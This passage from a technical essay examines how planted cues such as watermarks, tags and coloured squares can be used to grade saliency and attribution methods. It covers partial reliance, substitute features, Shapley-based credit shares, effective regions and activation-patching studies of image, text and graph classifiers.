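With 95% accuracy, the ratio is at least 10 if the ceiling is 50%, but only 2 if the ceiling is 90%.

The range is hard to find by searching. Fisher and colleagues give methods for linear models and some more flexible ones, but describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. Label reassignment gives a lower limit for neural networks without any search. Fisher and colleagues also warn that the ratio can depend on impossible combinations of features, which scrambling creates when the labels are natural.

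An experimenter who keeps the natural labels can still use retraining to look for a model that is as accurate as the original but ignores the tag. If a network trained without tags matches the original's accuracy, she can build such a model by erasing any tag from the input before applying that network. The lowest value is then no higher than 1, and accuracy cannot guarantee that a model relies on the tag.

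## Models that use the cue in part or have a substitute for it

A network trained on natural labels may use both a planted cue and the rest of the input's content. It may follow the cue on some inputs and the content on others, add the two together, or be able to predict the label from either one alone. The correct attribution map differs in each case, but a single accuracy figure isn't enough to distinguish them.

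### A thousand birds

Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 test pictures, half of gulls with a red square and half of terns with a blue square, all with their natural labels. She scores each network by the log-odds it gives the right answer. A positive score means the network is right, a negative score means it is wrong, and zero means it guesses and is right half the time. Three networks all score 4 on every intact picture, which is a probability of about 98% for the right answer.

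- The split network follows the square in the 400 pictures where the bird is small, and the bird in the other 600. Whichever it follows adds 4 if it points to the right class, subtracts 4 if it points to the wrong one, and adds nothing if it is missing.
- The adding network uses both in every picture. The right square adds 1.6 and the bird adds 2.4, while the wrong square subtracts 1.6.
- The either-or network scores 4 if the square or the bird points to the right class and nothing points to the other. If they disagree, or both are missing, it scores 0.

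| Test | Split network | Adding network | Either-or network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1,000 right, average score 4 | 1,000 right, average score 4 | 1,000 right, average score 4 |
| Square removed | 800 right, 2.4 | 1,000 right, 2.4 | 1,000 right, 4 |
| Bird masked, square kept | 700 right, 1.6 | 1,000 right, 1.6 | 1,000 right, 4 |
| Square swapped | 600 right, 0.8 | 1,000 right, 0.8 | 500 right, 0 |
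| Both removed | 500 right, 0 | 500 right, 0 | 500 right, 0 |

The split and adding networks have the same average score in every test, so she can distinguish them only by the number of right answers or the spread of scores across pictures. The adding and either-or networks get the same number right until she swaps the squares. Removing the square lowers the adding network's probability for the right answer from 98% to 92% in every picture, so it relies on the square. If she counted only right answers, she might conclude that it ignores the square, because it never makes a mistake while the bird is visible.

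The correct attribution maps differ too. The square should get 40% of the credit in every picture for the adding network, but all the credit in 400 pictures and none in the other 600 for the split network. A method that always gave the square 40% would be right about every picture for the adding network and wrong about every picture for the split network. An experimenter who checked only the square's average share of the attribution would miss the error, because that average would be correct for both networks.

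### Removing one feature at a time

A common test removes a method's highest-ranked features one at a time. Zhou and colleagues point out that this test fails for an OR rule when both features are present, because whichever feature is removed first will seem useless.

Suppose an X-ray contains both a tag and a lesion, and a network answers "positive" if it detects either. If the experimenter removes the tag first, the answer stays "positive" until she also removes the lesion, so the lesion seems solely responsible for the answer. If she removes the lesion first, the tag seems solely responsible. If she removes each feature separately, restoring the first before removing the second, the answer never changes. Her results would then suggest that neither feature matters, although the two together fully determine the answer.

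The test can still penalise a method for highlighting an irrelevant rib, but it can't show how to divide the credit between the tag and the lesion. The model's answer changes after two removals if the method ranks the tag and the lesion first and second, and after three if it ranks the rib between them.

Removing features in combination solves the problem, but ten features have 1,024 combinations. An experimenter who planted the cue can use an easier test that doesn't require knowing what the substitute is. She can insert the tag into an X-ray with neither feature, as in the earlier tests of the four X-ray rules, and see that the tag alone is enough.

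In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a natural case of substitution in PRUE, a network that finds crop fields by comparing two satellite images of the same place, one from the planting season and one from the harvest. They masked the regions that best matched a type of land and measured the change in the predicted probability of "field". For land with complex cultivation patterns, masking either image alone had almost no effect, but masking both had a large one. They conclude that PRUE has learned that such land looks different in the two seasons, but a simpler explanation is that either image contains enough evidence. For most other types of land that affected the output, such as inland waters, masking one image was enough to change it, so the two images are not substitutes for PRUE in general.

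### A watermark on four dogs in five

Clark and colleagues' experiment with pictures of cats and dogs is a well-measured case of partial reliance. They trained networks on pictures with the watermark mostly on dogs, equally often on both animals (balanced), or on neither. They tested every network on all three kinds of picture and report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC), which here is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat.

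| Watermarks in training | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The 0.92 alone is weak evidence that these networks relied on the watermark, since networks with no reason to use it reached about 0.89. The fall to 0.79 is much stronger evidence. But 0.79 is still far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so these networks also used the animals.

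The networks had a higher AUC with no watermarks (0.86) than with balanced ones (0.79) because AUC depends only on how a network ranks the pictures. If no picture has a watermark, every picture loses the same support for "dog", and the ranking hardly changes. If half the pictures have one, some cats move up the ranking toward "dog" and some dogs do not. A removal test measured by AUC can therefore understate how much a network relies on a cue.

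The three results for these networks are enough to estimate what happened when the watermark and the animal disagreed. Let *a* be the probability of ranking a pair correctly when only the dog has a watermark, and *b* the probability when only the cat has one. Assume that the networks rank pairs in which both animals have a watermark as well as pairs in which neither does, which is 0.86. Counting how often each kind of pair occurs gives

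0.92 = 0.64*a* + 0.32 × 0.86 + 0.04*b*

0.79 = 0.25*a* + 0.50 × 0.86 + 0.25*b*

Solving these with the unrounded figures gives *a* ≈ 0.98 and *b* ≈ 0.45. When only the cat had a watermark, the networks ranked the cat as more dog-like slightly more than half the time. The watermark and the animal thus had almost equal influence on the ranking, so an ideal map that attributed the output entirely to the watermark would be badly wrong.

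The attribution maps reflected little of this. A watermark roughly doubled the attribution to its area in all the networks, and attribution to that area was highest in the networks trained without watermarks.

That last result is only partly due to errors in the methods. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs, so the unfamiliar mark did affect their outputs and deserved some attribution. The networks trained on balanced watermarks are a fairer comparison because their AUC barely changed between tests. All five methods gave the watermark more attribution in the networks that relied on it than in the balanced ones, but the difference was very small.

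Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the colours encoded in reverse, so that dark pixels had high numbers. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about equally well, but two of the methods, GradientSHAP and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), now gave the area less attribution when the watermark was present. The results of these two methods seem to depend more on the numbers that encode the pixels than on what the networks learned.

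Their second study used brightness, which affects the whole picture. They darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. The AUC was 0.97 on pictures altered this way, 0.87 with normal brightness and 0.64 when brightness was unrelated to the class, so these networks relied on their cue more heavily than the watermark networks did on theirs. For four of the five methods, the share of attribution on brightness again depended mainly on how bright the picture was. Deconvolution was the exception. It gave brightness a slightly higher share in altered pictures, both dark and light, but only for networks trained to use brightness, which is the kind of difference a working method should produce.

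### Planting the cue more often

An experimenter can weaken a cue by putting it on fewer examples of its class, by sometimes putting it on the wrong class, or by changing how well the content competes with the cue. Several studies have taken the first approach, training a new network for each proportion of examples with the cue.

In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures. Accuracy was similar on test pictures with and without watermarks until more than 25% of the training zebras had a watermark. Beyond that, the gap grew from 3.6 percentage points to 50. At 50, the network answered "zebra" if it found a watermark and "horse" otherwise, which gives 100% accuracy with the watermarks and 50% without.

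That rule can reach 100% only if the test horses have no watermarks, so the comparison shows what happens to zebras but not whether adding a watermark makes the network classify a horse as a zebra. A network that classified any image with stripes or a watermark as a zebra would show almost no gap. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, adding the square to ships revealed reliance at much lower rates than testing dogs without it, so Hinns and Martens might have found a threshold well below 25% if they had included watermarked horses in the test.

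Their saliency maps did change earlier. Hinns and Martens averaged the attribution over named parts of each picture, such as the eyes and the mane, and ranked the parts. The watermark clearly stood out once about 15% of the training zebras had one. They interpret this as reliance that accuracy doesn't reveal, and they may well be right. The adding network shows how a cue can affect every score without causing a mistake, and the watermark was equally conspicuous for every network because they used the same test pictures. They could have checked directly by comparing the networks' scores for the same zebra with and without the watermark.

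De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, used cucumbers, taxis and zebras, the same classes as the earlier caption experiment. They tagged 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training pictures with a letter in a coloured square: "C" for cucumber, "T" for taxi and "Z" for zebra. They then tested 200 pictures per class with the tags swapped, putting "T" on cucumbers, "Z" on taxis and "C" on zebras. As the share of tagged training pictures rose, accuracy fell much faster on cucumbers than on the other classes, and the models labelled most cucumbers "taxi". Accuracy on taxis stayed high until every training picture had a tag.

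The difference may come more from the tags than from the vehicles and vegetables. The networks made little use of the "Z", and the one trained on fully tagged pictures classified anything without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra. Putting a "Z" on a taxi was therefore almost the same as removing its tag. High accuracy on those pictures shows that the networks could recognise taxis without the "T", but they might have started misclassifying taxis much sooner if the taxis had carried a "C".

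In text, far lower rates can be enough. Eshuijs and colleagues found a significant effect when the actors' names occurred in only 0.1% of the training reviews. They also weakened the cue in the second way, by letting each name sometimes appear in reviews of the wrong class. At the same frequency, a name that matched its class only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4% on reviews whose class contradicted it. The threshold may be low because GPT-2 had learned to recognise names before this training, whereas the zebra networks had to learn what a watermark looks like.

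Tokas and colleagues put a coloured block, a different colour for each class, on 0% to 100% of the training pictures in steps of ten. They measured reliance as the accuracy on clean pictures minus the accuracy on pictures with blocks at the training rate. The gap became steadily more negative as the rate *s* rose, but part of this is arithmetic. If the experimenter chooses at random which test pictures get a block, then

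gap = *s* × (accuracy without blocks − accuracy with blocks on every picture)

If a network gained 20 points from a block at every rate *s*, its gap would be −2 points at *s* = 10% and −20 at *s* = 100%, even though its reliance was the same. Dividing the gap by *s* removes this effect.

| Study | Change to the test inputs | Rate at which accuracy starts to depend on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Hinns and Martens | Watermark present or absent on zebras | Just above 25% of zebras |
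| De Santis and colleagues, cucumbers | Taxi tag on cucumbers | Low rates (25% was the lowest above zero) |
| De Santis and colleagues, taxis | Zebra tag on taxis | Only at 100% |
| *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* | Dog square on ships | Low rates |
| *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* | No square on dogs | Close to 100% of dogs |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Name contradicts the review | 0.1% of all reviews or lower |
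| Tokas and colleagues | Blocks present or absent | No single threshold, the gap widens with the rate |

The thresholds range from a thousandth of the data to nearly all of it, and two of the studies found both a low and a high threshold for the same networks. There is no safe rate to look up, so an experimenter has to test her own network with the change that matters for her purpose.

### Sharing the credit between bird and cue

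Zhou and colleagues kept the cue perfectly reliable and changed the strength of its competitor by varying *r*, the probability that a photograph keeps its original label, from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They trained 120 networks, all with over 95% accuracy, using five kinds of cue, two pairs of similar species and two pairs that are easy to tell apart.

For intermediate values of *r*, there is no agreed answer to how much attribution the cue should get. Zhou and colleagues used the Shapley value, which here averages the accuracy the network gains from adding the cue before the original content and from adding it afterward.

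Let *p* be the network's accuracy. By Zhou and colleagues' definition of accuracy from a subset of features, the figure is 0.5 with neither, *p* with the cue alone, *p* with both, and at most *r* with the content alone. When the cue joins first, it adds *p* − 0.5. When it joins second, it adds at least *p* − *r*. The cue's value is the average of the two, and the total to divide is *p* − 0.5, so

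cue's share ≥ ½[(*p* − 0.5) + (*p* − *r*)] ÷ (*p* − 0.5) = (2*p* − *r* − 0.5) ÷ (2*p* − 1)

For a near-perfect network, *p* is about 1 and the bound becomes 1.5 − *r*.

With *r* = 0.8, the cue adds 50 percentage points if it comes first and at least 20 if it comes second. The average is at least 35 of the total 50 points, so the cue should get at least 70% of the credit. With *r* = 1, it adds 50 points if it comes first but may add nothing if it comes second, so its share is at least 50%. At 95% accuracy, the bounds fall to about 67% and 44%.

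Few of the saliency maps behaved as this predicts. For watermarks, SHAP attributed less to the cue as *r* rose, and the gradient method stayed roughly within the permitted range, but only for pictures with the watermark. For the other cues, neither method showed the pattern, although SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values. The maps also didn't clearly differ between similar and distinct species, even though a network can make better use of the bird when the species are easy to tell apart.

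This counts against the methods only if the Shapley value is the right standard, and Zhou and colleagues have doubts about that. They attribute the cue's full accuracy on its own to a "mechanical application" of the Shapley calculation and leave open whether it is reasonable.

The case of *r* = 0.8 gives a further reason for doubt. The cue and the bird then disagree in a fifth of ordinary pictures, so a network that gets every picture right must follow the cue whether or not the bird agrees with it. Changing the bird would never change its answer. But the definition does not give the cue all the credit. For a given photograph, two independently drawn labels match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the content alone has an "accuracy" of 68%. The bird therefore gets

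½ × [(68 − 50) + (100 − 100)] = 9 points out of 50, or 18%

The 18% reflects the bird's correlation with the label, not any influence on the network's answers. The bound of 1.5 − *r* is therefore not a minimum level of reliance. The lesion network already showed this for *r* = 1, since it ignores the tag.

The networks' accuracy is a better guide. A network with 95% accuracy at *r* = 0.8 is wrong on 5% of pictures, so it can follow the bird on at most a quarter of the 20% where the bird and the cue disagree. The bird may still affect how confident the network is, but it can rarely determine the answer. SHAP's decline as *r* rose therefore agrees with the Shapley value, but the networks had little room to shift their answers towards the bird until *r* was close to 1.

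### Choosing an answer key

An experimenter grading attribution maps has to decide what to do with networks that rely only partly on the cue. She can discard them, use them only for comparisons, or accept a range of answers.

Discarding these models is the simplest option and gives the clearest verdicts. Adebayo and colleagues do this by requiring a high spurious score before they grade any map. If swapping the cue reverses nearly every answer, a map that highlights the bird is probably wrong. The entry test has to include swapping or removing the cue, because an either-or network could pass a test that only inserts it.

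However, the remaining networks may be unlike those that people need to explain. Hinns and Martens mention a well-known watermark that appears on about 20% of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection. In their experiment, a watermark at that rate hardly affected accuracy. A method that finds the cue when the network uses nothing else may still miss it in a network that also uses the horse.

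An experimenter who compares networks doesn't have to decide what share of the credit is correct. The experimenter ranks several networks by how much they rely on the cue and checks whether a method's attributions to the cue give the same order. De Santis and colleagues found that their method's attributions to the cucumber and to the "T" tag closely followed the results of the swap test. An older method, TCAV, gave high scores to both the objects and the tags in every network that had seen tags, because it counts only whether a concept pushes the output up or down, not by how much. Tokas and colleagues instead checked whether attribution to the real content fell as networks came to depend on the coloured block. Across 11 networks, their method's correlation with the loss of performance was 0.85 for photographs of faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes, while TCAV's was 0.27 and −0.42.

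This approach works only if every network gets the same test pictures, since otherwise a method could succeed by responding to how conspicuous the cue is. Average scores are a safer measure of reliance than accuracy after removal, which would rank the adding network level with one that ignores the square. The test checks the ranking but not the size of the shares, so a method that gave the cue 5% in one network and 10% in another would pass even if the correct shares were 50% and 100%. Still, Clark and colleagues' results show that the test is demanding enough to be useful, because all five of their methods gave the watermark more attribution in networks trained without watermarks than in networks that had learned to use it.

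Accepting a range makes the most sense when the network has a substitute for the cue, but the range should come from the trained network, not from *r*. For each picture, the experimenter can measure how much the score falls when the square is removed from the intact picture, and how much it rises when the square is added to a picture with the bird masked. Dividing each change by the full score gives the two ends of the range. For the adding network, both ends are 40%, so only one answer is right. For the split network, both are 100% in some pictures and 0% in the others. For the either-or network, the ends are 0% and 100%, so a map could put all the credit on the square, all on the bird, or anything in between.

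Such a wide range can't rank methods that highlight either feature, though it still counts against a map that highlights the sky. It also depends on masking the bird without creating a strange picture, which is often the hardest part. If the masking is unreliable, it is better to leave out pictures where removing the square changes little and the square alone seems to be enough, and to grade the maps on the rest.

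## Which pixels and which predictions the guarantee covers

Suppose a coin toss decides every label and a network still scores 95% on new pictures. The network must then rely on the planted cue. To grade an attribution map for one of these pictures, the experimenter also has to know which pixels the map should highlight. These may include pixels outside the visible watermark, because a network can also base its prediction on a place where there is no watermark.

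### An empty top edge

Suppose every picture labelled "gull" has a watermark along the top edge and every picture labelled "tern" has one along the bottom edge. One network checks only the top edge and answers "gull" if it finds a watermark and "tern" otherwise. Another checks only the bottom edge and answers "tern" if it finds a watermark and "gull" otherwise.

| Picture | Network that checks the top | Network that checks the bottom |
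|---|---|---|
| Watermark at the top | gull | gull |
| Watermark at the bottom | tern | tern |
| No watermark | tern | gull |
| Watermarks at both edges | gull | tern |

Ordinary pictures have exactly one watermark, so both networks score 100%. In a tern picture, erasing the watermark at the bottom does not affect the network that checks the top, but adding one at the top changes its answer to "gull". A correct map for this network would highlight the empty strip along the top. An experimenter who counted only the visible watermark as correct would score that map zero.

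Zhou and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting every place that any of the planted changes could have altered. Let *q*(*m*ₗ, *x*) be the picture that results from applying change *m*ₗ to picture *x*. The effective region of that change is the set of pixels it alters:

φₗ(*x*) = { *i* : [*q*(*m*ₗ, *x*)]ᵢ ≠ *x*ᵢ }

The joint effective region combines these sets for all the changes, whichever class they belong to:

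φ∪(*x*) = φ₁(*x*) ∪ φ₂(*x*) ∪ … ∪ φ_L(*x*)

In the example, the region consists of both edges. Every pixel outside it has the same value whichever label the coin toss gives, so those pixels cannot help predict the label. Zhou and colleagues object that Yang and Kim's benchmark and the birds-on-sky example counted only the region of the target class's own cue, so they could reject correct maps.

The joint region limits where the right answer can be but does not identify it. A map that highlights the bottom edge gets a perfect score even for the network that checks the top. To tell the two networks apart, the experimenter needs pictures with both watermarks or neither.

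If only one class has a watermark, the joint region also applies to the pictures without one. Zhou and colleagues' watermark was the text "IMG" and four random digits, placed at random inside a fixed rectangle, so the joint region is the whole rectangle. A few letters may be enough for the network to classify a marked picture, but all of the rectangle may matter in an unmarked picture because the text could have been anywhere in it.

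Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network predicts a default class when it detects no watermark. This helps explain why the methods they tested often did worse on unmarked pictures. LIME, for example, hides parts of a picture, which can remove a watermark but is unlikely to create one.

*What is Missing?* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, which is to also compute attribution scores for a class on pictures of other classes. Attribution methods usually explain a class using pictures of that class, which lack the feature whose absence matters. In the example, the experimenter would take a gull picture and see which pixels count against "tern". If the network uses the top of the picture, the watermark there should get a negative score. According to the paper, a negative score is not proof, because attribution maps can be noisy. The score also comes from a gull picture, so it is only indirect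 evidence about any particular tern picture.

### A hole in the shape of a dog

A region can also reveal what lies outside it. A background with a dog-shaped hole still indicates a dog. Zhou and colleagues note that the ideal map for dogs on bamboo might therefore equally describe a network that recognises dogs by their outline.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) give figures in *Noise or Signal* that indicate how much an outline can reveal. They trained a network to recognise nine classes of object, such as dogs and vehicles, on randomly chosen backgrounds that did not help to predict the class. They then tested the network on pictures with the object removed.

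| What replaced the object | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Black, in the object's exact shape | 26.7% |
| A black box around the object's position | 15.3% |
| The same box, filled with pieces of the background | 14.6% |
| (Guessing) | 11.1% |

The outline probably accounts for most of the gap between the first two rows, although an automatic cut-out can also leave bits of the object around the edges. A box also reveals the object's size. A network trained on objects against plain black scored about 23% on the pictures with boxes.

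Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, found a similar leak in models that identify individual jaguars. They divided each model's score on the background alone by its score on the jaguar alone. With a black jaguar-shaped hole in the background, the ratio averaged 0.501 over 102 models, and 12 models did at least as well with the background as with the jaguar. When image-generating software filled the hole with vegetation, the average fell to 0.396 and the count to three. Part of the fall may come from the loss of real background, because their settings filled each jaguar's convex hull, which includes a little of it. The two ratios ranked the models almost identically, so the hole mainly exaggerated how much the models could learn from the background.

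Generated fillings can add information. Xiao and colleagues avoided them because the software might have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues instructed their software to add plants and no animals.

With planted cues, a simpler solution is to cut the joint region, meaning both edges, out of every picture, so that the holes are identical. Cutting out only the visible watermark would leave a hole at the top for gulls and at the bottom for terns, and its position would reveal the label. Tests that delete whichever pixels a method ranks highest lack this protection, so *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a test with the filling that Rong and colleagues designed to hide the shape of the deleted area.

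### Half a house

Inside the joint region, a network may use only part of the cue, such as one corner of a square. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber and colleagues examined this for planted houses. They attached 80 houses to a random graph of 300 nodes and trained a three-layer graph network to classify each node as the top of a house, a shoulder, a bottom corner or none of these. They then gave the network only a piece of the graph around a node and calculated the entropy of its prediction:

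*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the probability that the network assigns to class *k*. Entropy is zero if the network is certain and highest if it assigns all four classes the same probability. If the whole house is the best explanation, the network should be more certain when it is given the house than when it is given an arbitrary piece.

| What the network sees | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
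|---|---|---|---|
| The house | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Everything within its normal reach | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| The node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For top nodes, the house was hardly better than the node alone. For shoulder nodes, it was slightly worse than everything within reach. Low entropy can also mean that a network is confidently wrong, so Himmelhuber and colleagues also checked whether the predictions for left shoulders were correct. The house led to the correct class in nearly all cases, but so did the square alone and the triangle alone, with similarly low entropy.

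Either piece is therefore enough for most of these nodes. The test never removes one piece while leaving the rest of the graph in place, so it does not show which piece the network uses when it is given the complete house. Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend searching for the piece with the best result and treating it as the known answer. When two pieces do equally well, that would penalise a map for highlighting the piece that was not chosen.

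Partial use matters most for recall, the share of the planted cue that a method finds. Himmelhuber and colleagues kept the six edges that the method GNNExplainer ranked highest and measured its recall against all six edges of the house. Recall averaged 0.65 for top nodes, 0.51 for shoulders and 0.57 for bottom nodes. A method that correctly found only the square, which has four of the six edges, would have a recall of 0.67, and one that found only the triangle, which has three, would have 0.50. We would expect about the same figures as GNNExplainer's from a good method if the network needed only half a house.

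But they are also what one might expect from a poor method. When the network received only the six selected edges, its prediction changed for 66% of the top nodes, even though recall was highest for those nodes. GNNExplainer had probably left out edges the network needed, unless the prediction changed because the cut-down graph was unfamiliar. This test is more informative than recall because it uses the network's behaviour and does not assume the whole house matters.

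The same problem occurs in text. Bastings and colleagues planted an ordered-pair shortcut in which the first of the two tokens reveals the label. They score a method by the share of its two top-ranked tokens that belong to the pair. If a model uses only the first token, a method that ranks that token first and an ordinary word second scores 0.5, even though it has found everything the model uses.

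The single tokens scattered through the training texts gave the models a reason to check for both tokens. But Bastings and colleagues measured accuracy on texts with both tokens and on unmodified texts with neither, so their tests would not expose a model that ignored the second token. Deleting the second token and recording the change in output would expose such a model.

For the LSTM trained on Wikipedia comments, a reader had to go through the top 13 tokens in the gradient-size ranking, on average, to find both tokens. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether this was because of the method or the model.

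Zhou and colleagues set a lower requirement for rationale models, in which one part selects words from a text and another part classifies the text from those words alone. In their beer-review data, all the articles in a review pointed to the same label, so a single "a" or "the" was enough. They therefore require the selection to include at least one article and consider more desirable. One model tended to select the first few words of each review and missed many articles, but was still over 97% accurate. The classifier never received the missing articles, so the low recall did not misrepresent what it used.

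To measure recall, an experimenter should first test the parts of the cue separately. If the cue is a square, she could repaint one quarter at a time, then show each quarter without the other three. The second test is necessary because the quarters may be able to replace one another.

### From average accuracy to a single picture

Accuracy is an average, so it limits how many predictions can be independent of the cue but does not identify them. Suppose some photographs get the same answer from a network whether they have a red or a blue square. Let *u* be their share of all photographs. If each photograph keeps its original label with probability *r*, where *r* is at least 0.5, the answer to such a photograph is wrong with a probability of at least 1 − *r*. These photographs alone therefore produce an error rate of at least *u*(1 − *r*). If the network's expected accuracy is *p*, it follows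 that

*u* ≤ (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

With 95% accuracy, the square may have no effect on the answer for up to 10% of photographs if *r* = 0.5, 25% if *r* = 0.8 and 50% if *r* = 0.9. With *r* = 1, there is no useful limit.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that features outside the cue may affect their networks' predictions, but they count only the errors, which are at most 5%. With labels set by coin toss, a network could be making up to 10% of its predictions without using the square, because it would still get half of those right by chance.

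The experimenter can check whether a particular picture belongs to the 10% by running it through the network with each colour of square and comparing the outputs. If the answer changes, this prediction depends on the square. If only the score changes, the square affects the prediction but does not decide the answer. If neither changes, the colour of the square had no effect on this prediction while the bird was in view, even though the network relies on it for most other pictures.

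Comparing pictures one by one can also reveal changes that cancel out in the average. When Xiao and colleagues moved test objects to randomly chosen backgrounds, the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary pictures fell from 86.0% to 53.6%, a drop of about 32 percentage points. About 35% of the pictures went from right to wrong, and about 3% went from wrong to right because the original background had misled the network.

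Xiao and colleagues conclude that the network needs the background for 35% of pictures, but that figure is probably too high. Even moving objects to other backgrounds from the same class lowered accuracy to 73.8%, so some of the errors probably came from rough edges and other traces of editing.

One replacement may also miss a dependence that another would reveal. For 87.5% of objects, Xiao and colleagues could find a background that made a network predict the background's class. This problem does not arise when the experimenter planted only a red and a blue square, because a single swap covers every version of the cue.

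*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) applies a paired test to each patch of a picture by deleting only that patch and recording how far the score for the target class falls. It then checks whether the attribution map ranks the patches in the same order as the score drops. The deletions do not depend on the picture's content or label, so their shape gives no information about the class. Like any test that removes one feature at a time, this one can miss a cue that appears in two patches when either patch is enough to support the prediction.

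### A cue that spreads from its location

Even when a prediction clearly depends on certain pixels, the network may not keep the information from those pixels in the same place. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu followed visual cues through two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Their main tests used images of birds on land or water backgrounds, and of cars with a matching scene and a second object.

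They ran each picture through the network with and without the cue, and kept it only if removing the cue clearly lowered the score for the predicted class. They then ran the original picture again, but at one layer replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the run without the cue. The later layers worked as usual. They measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

*W* = (original score − score after replacement) ÷ (original score − score without the cue)

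Suppose the score is 8 with the cue and 5 without it. If replacing the activations at an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, *W* is 0.9 and the replacement removed most of the cue's effect. If the same replacement at a later layer lowers the score only to 7.7, *W* is 0.1.

Wang and Lu call it "lock-in" when *W* stays at or below 0.2 for at least three consecutive layers. This happened for 86% to 93% of the cues, depending on the network and the pictures. The median starting point of lock-in was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. In most cases, the differences between the two runs had begun to spread beyond the cue's location while replacing the activations there still worked.

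In the study's subtitle, classifiers keep using cues "after they are removed", where removal means replacing activations inside the network. Removing the cue from the picture removes its whole effect by definition, so the result does not weaken removal or swap tests on the input. It also does not affect the joint effective region, which consists of input pixels.

It does weaken claims about position that rely on a network's later layers. Grad-CAM, for example, usually builds its map from activations in a late layer, and people take each location on the map to represent the matching part of the picture. If information about the background has spread to the bird's location by then, the map could highlight the bird even though the prediction depends on the water behind it. Similarly, if an experimenter replaces the activations at a watermark's location in a late layer and the output stays the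 same, the network may still rely on the watermark.

Wang and Lu claim only that the cue's original location no longer controls its effect, and leave open whether a different intervention could still remove it. The transformer's design explains part of its result. A standard vision transformer gathers information in an extra "class token", which has no position in the picture, and computes its prediction from that token. Wang and Lu never replace this token, so replacing image patches after the last layer could not change the prediction. The ResNet-50 result is more informative because that network averages over all locations before making its prediction. Both networks were processing backgrounds and whole objects, and a small watermark in a corner might spread earlier or later than those did.
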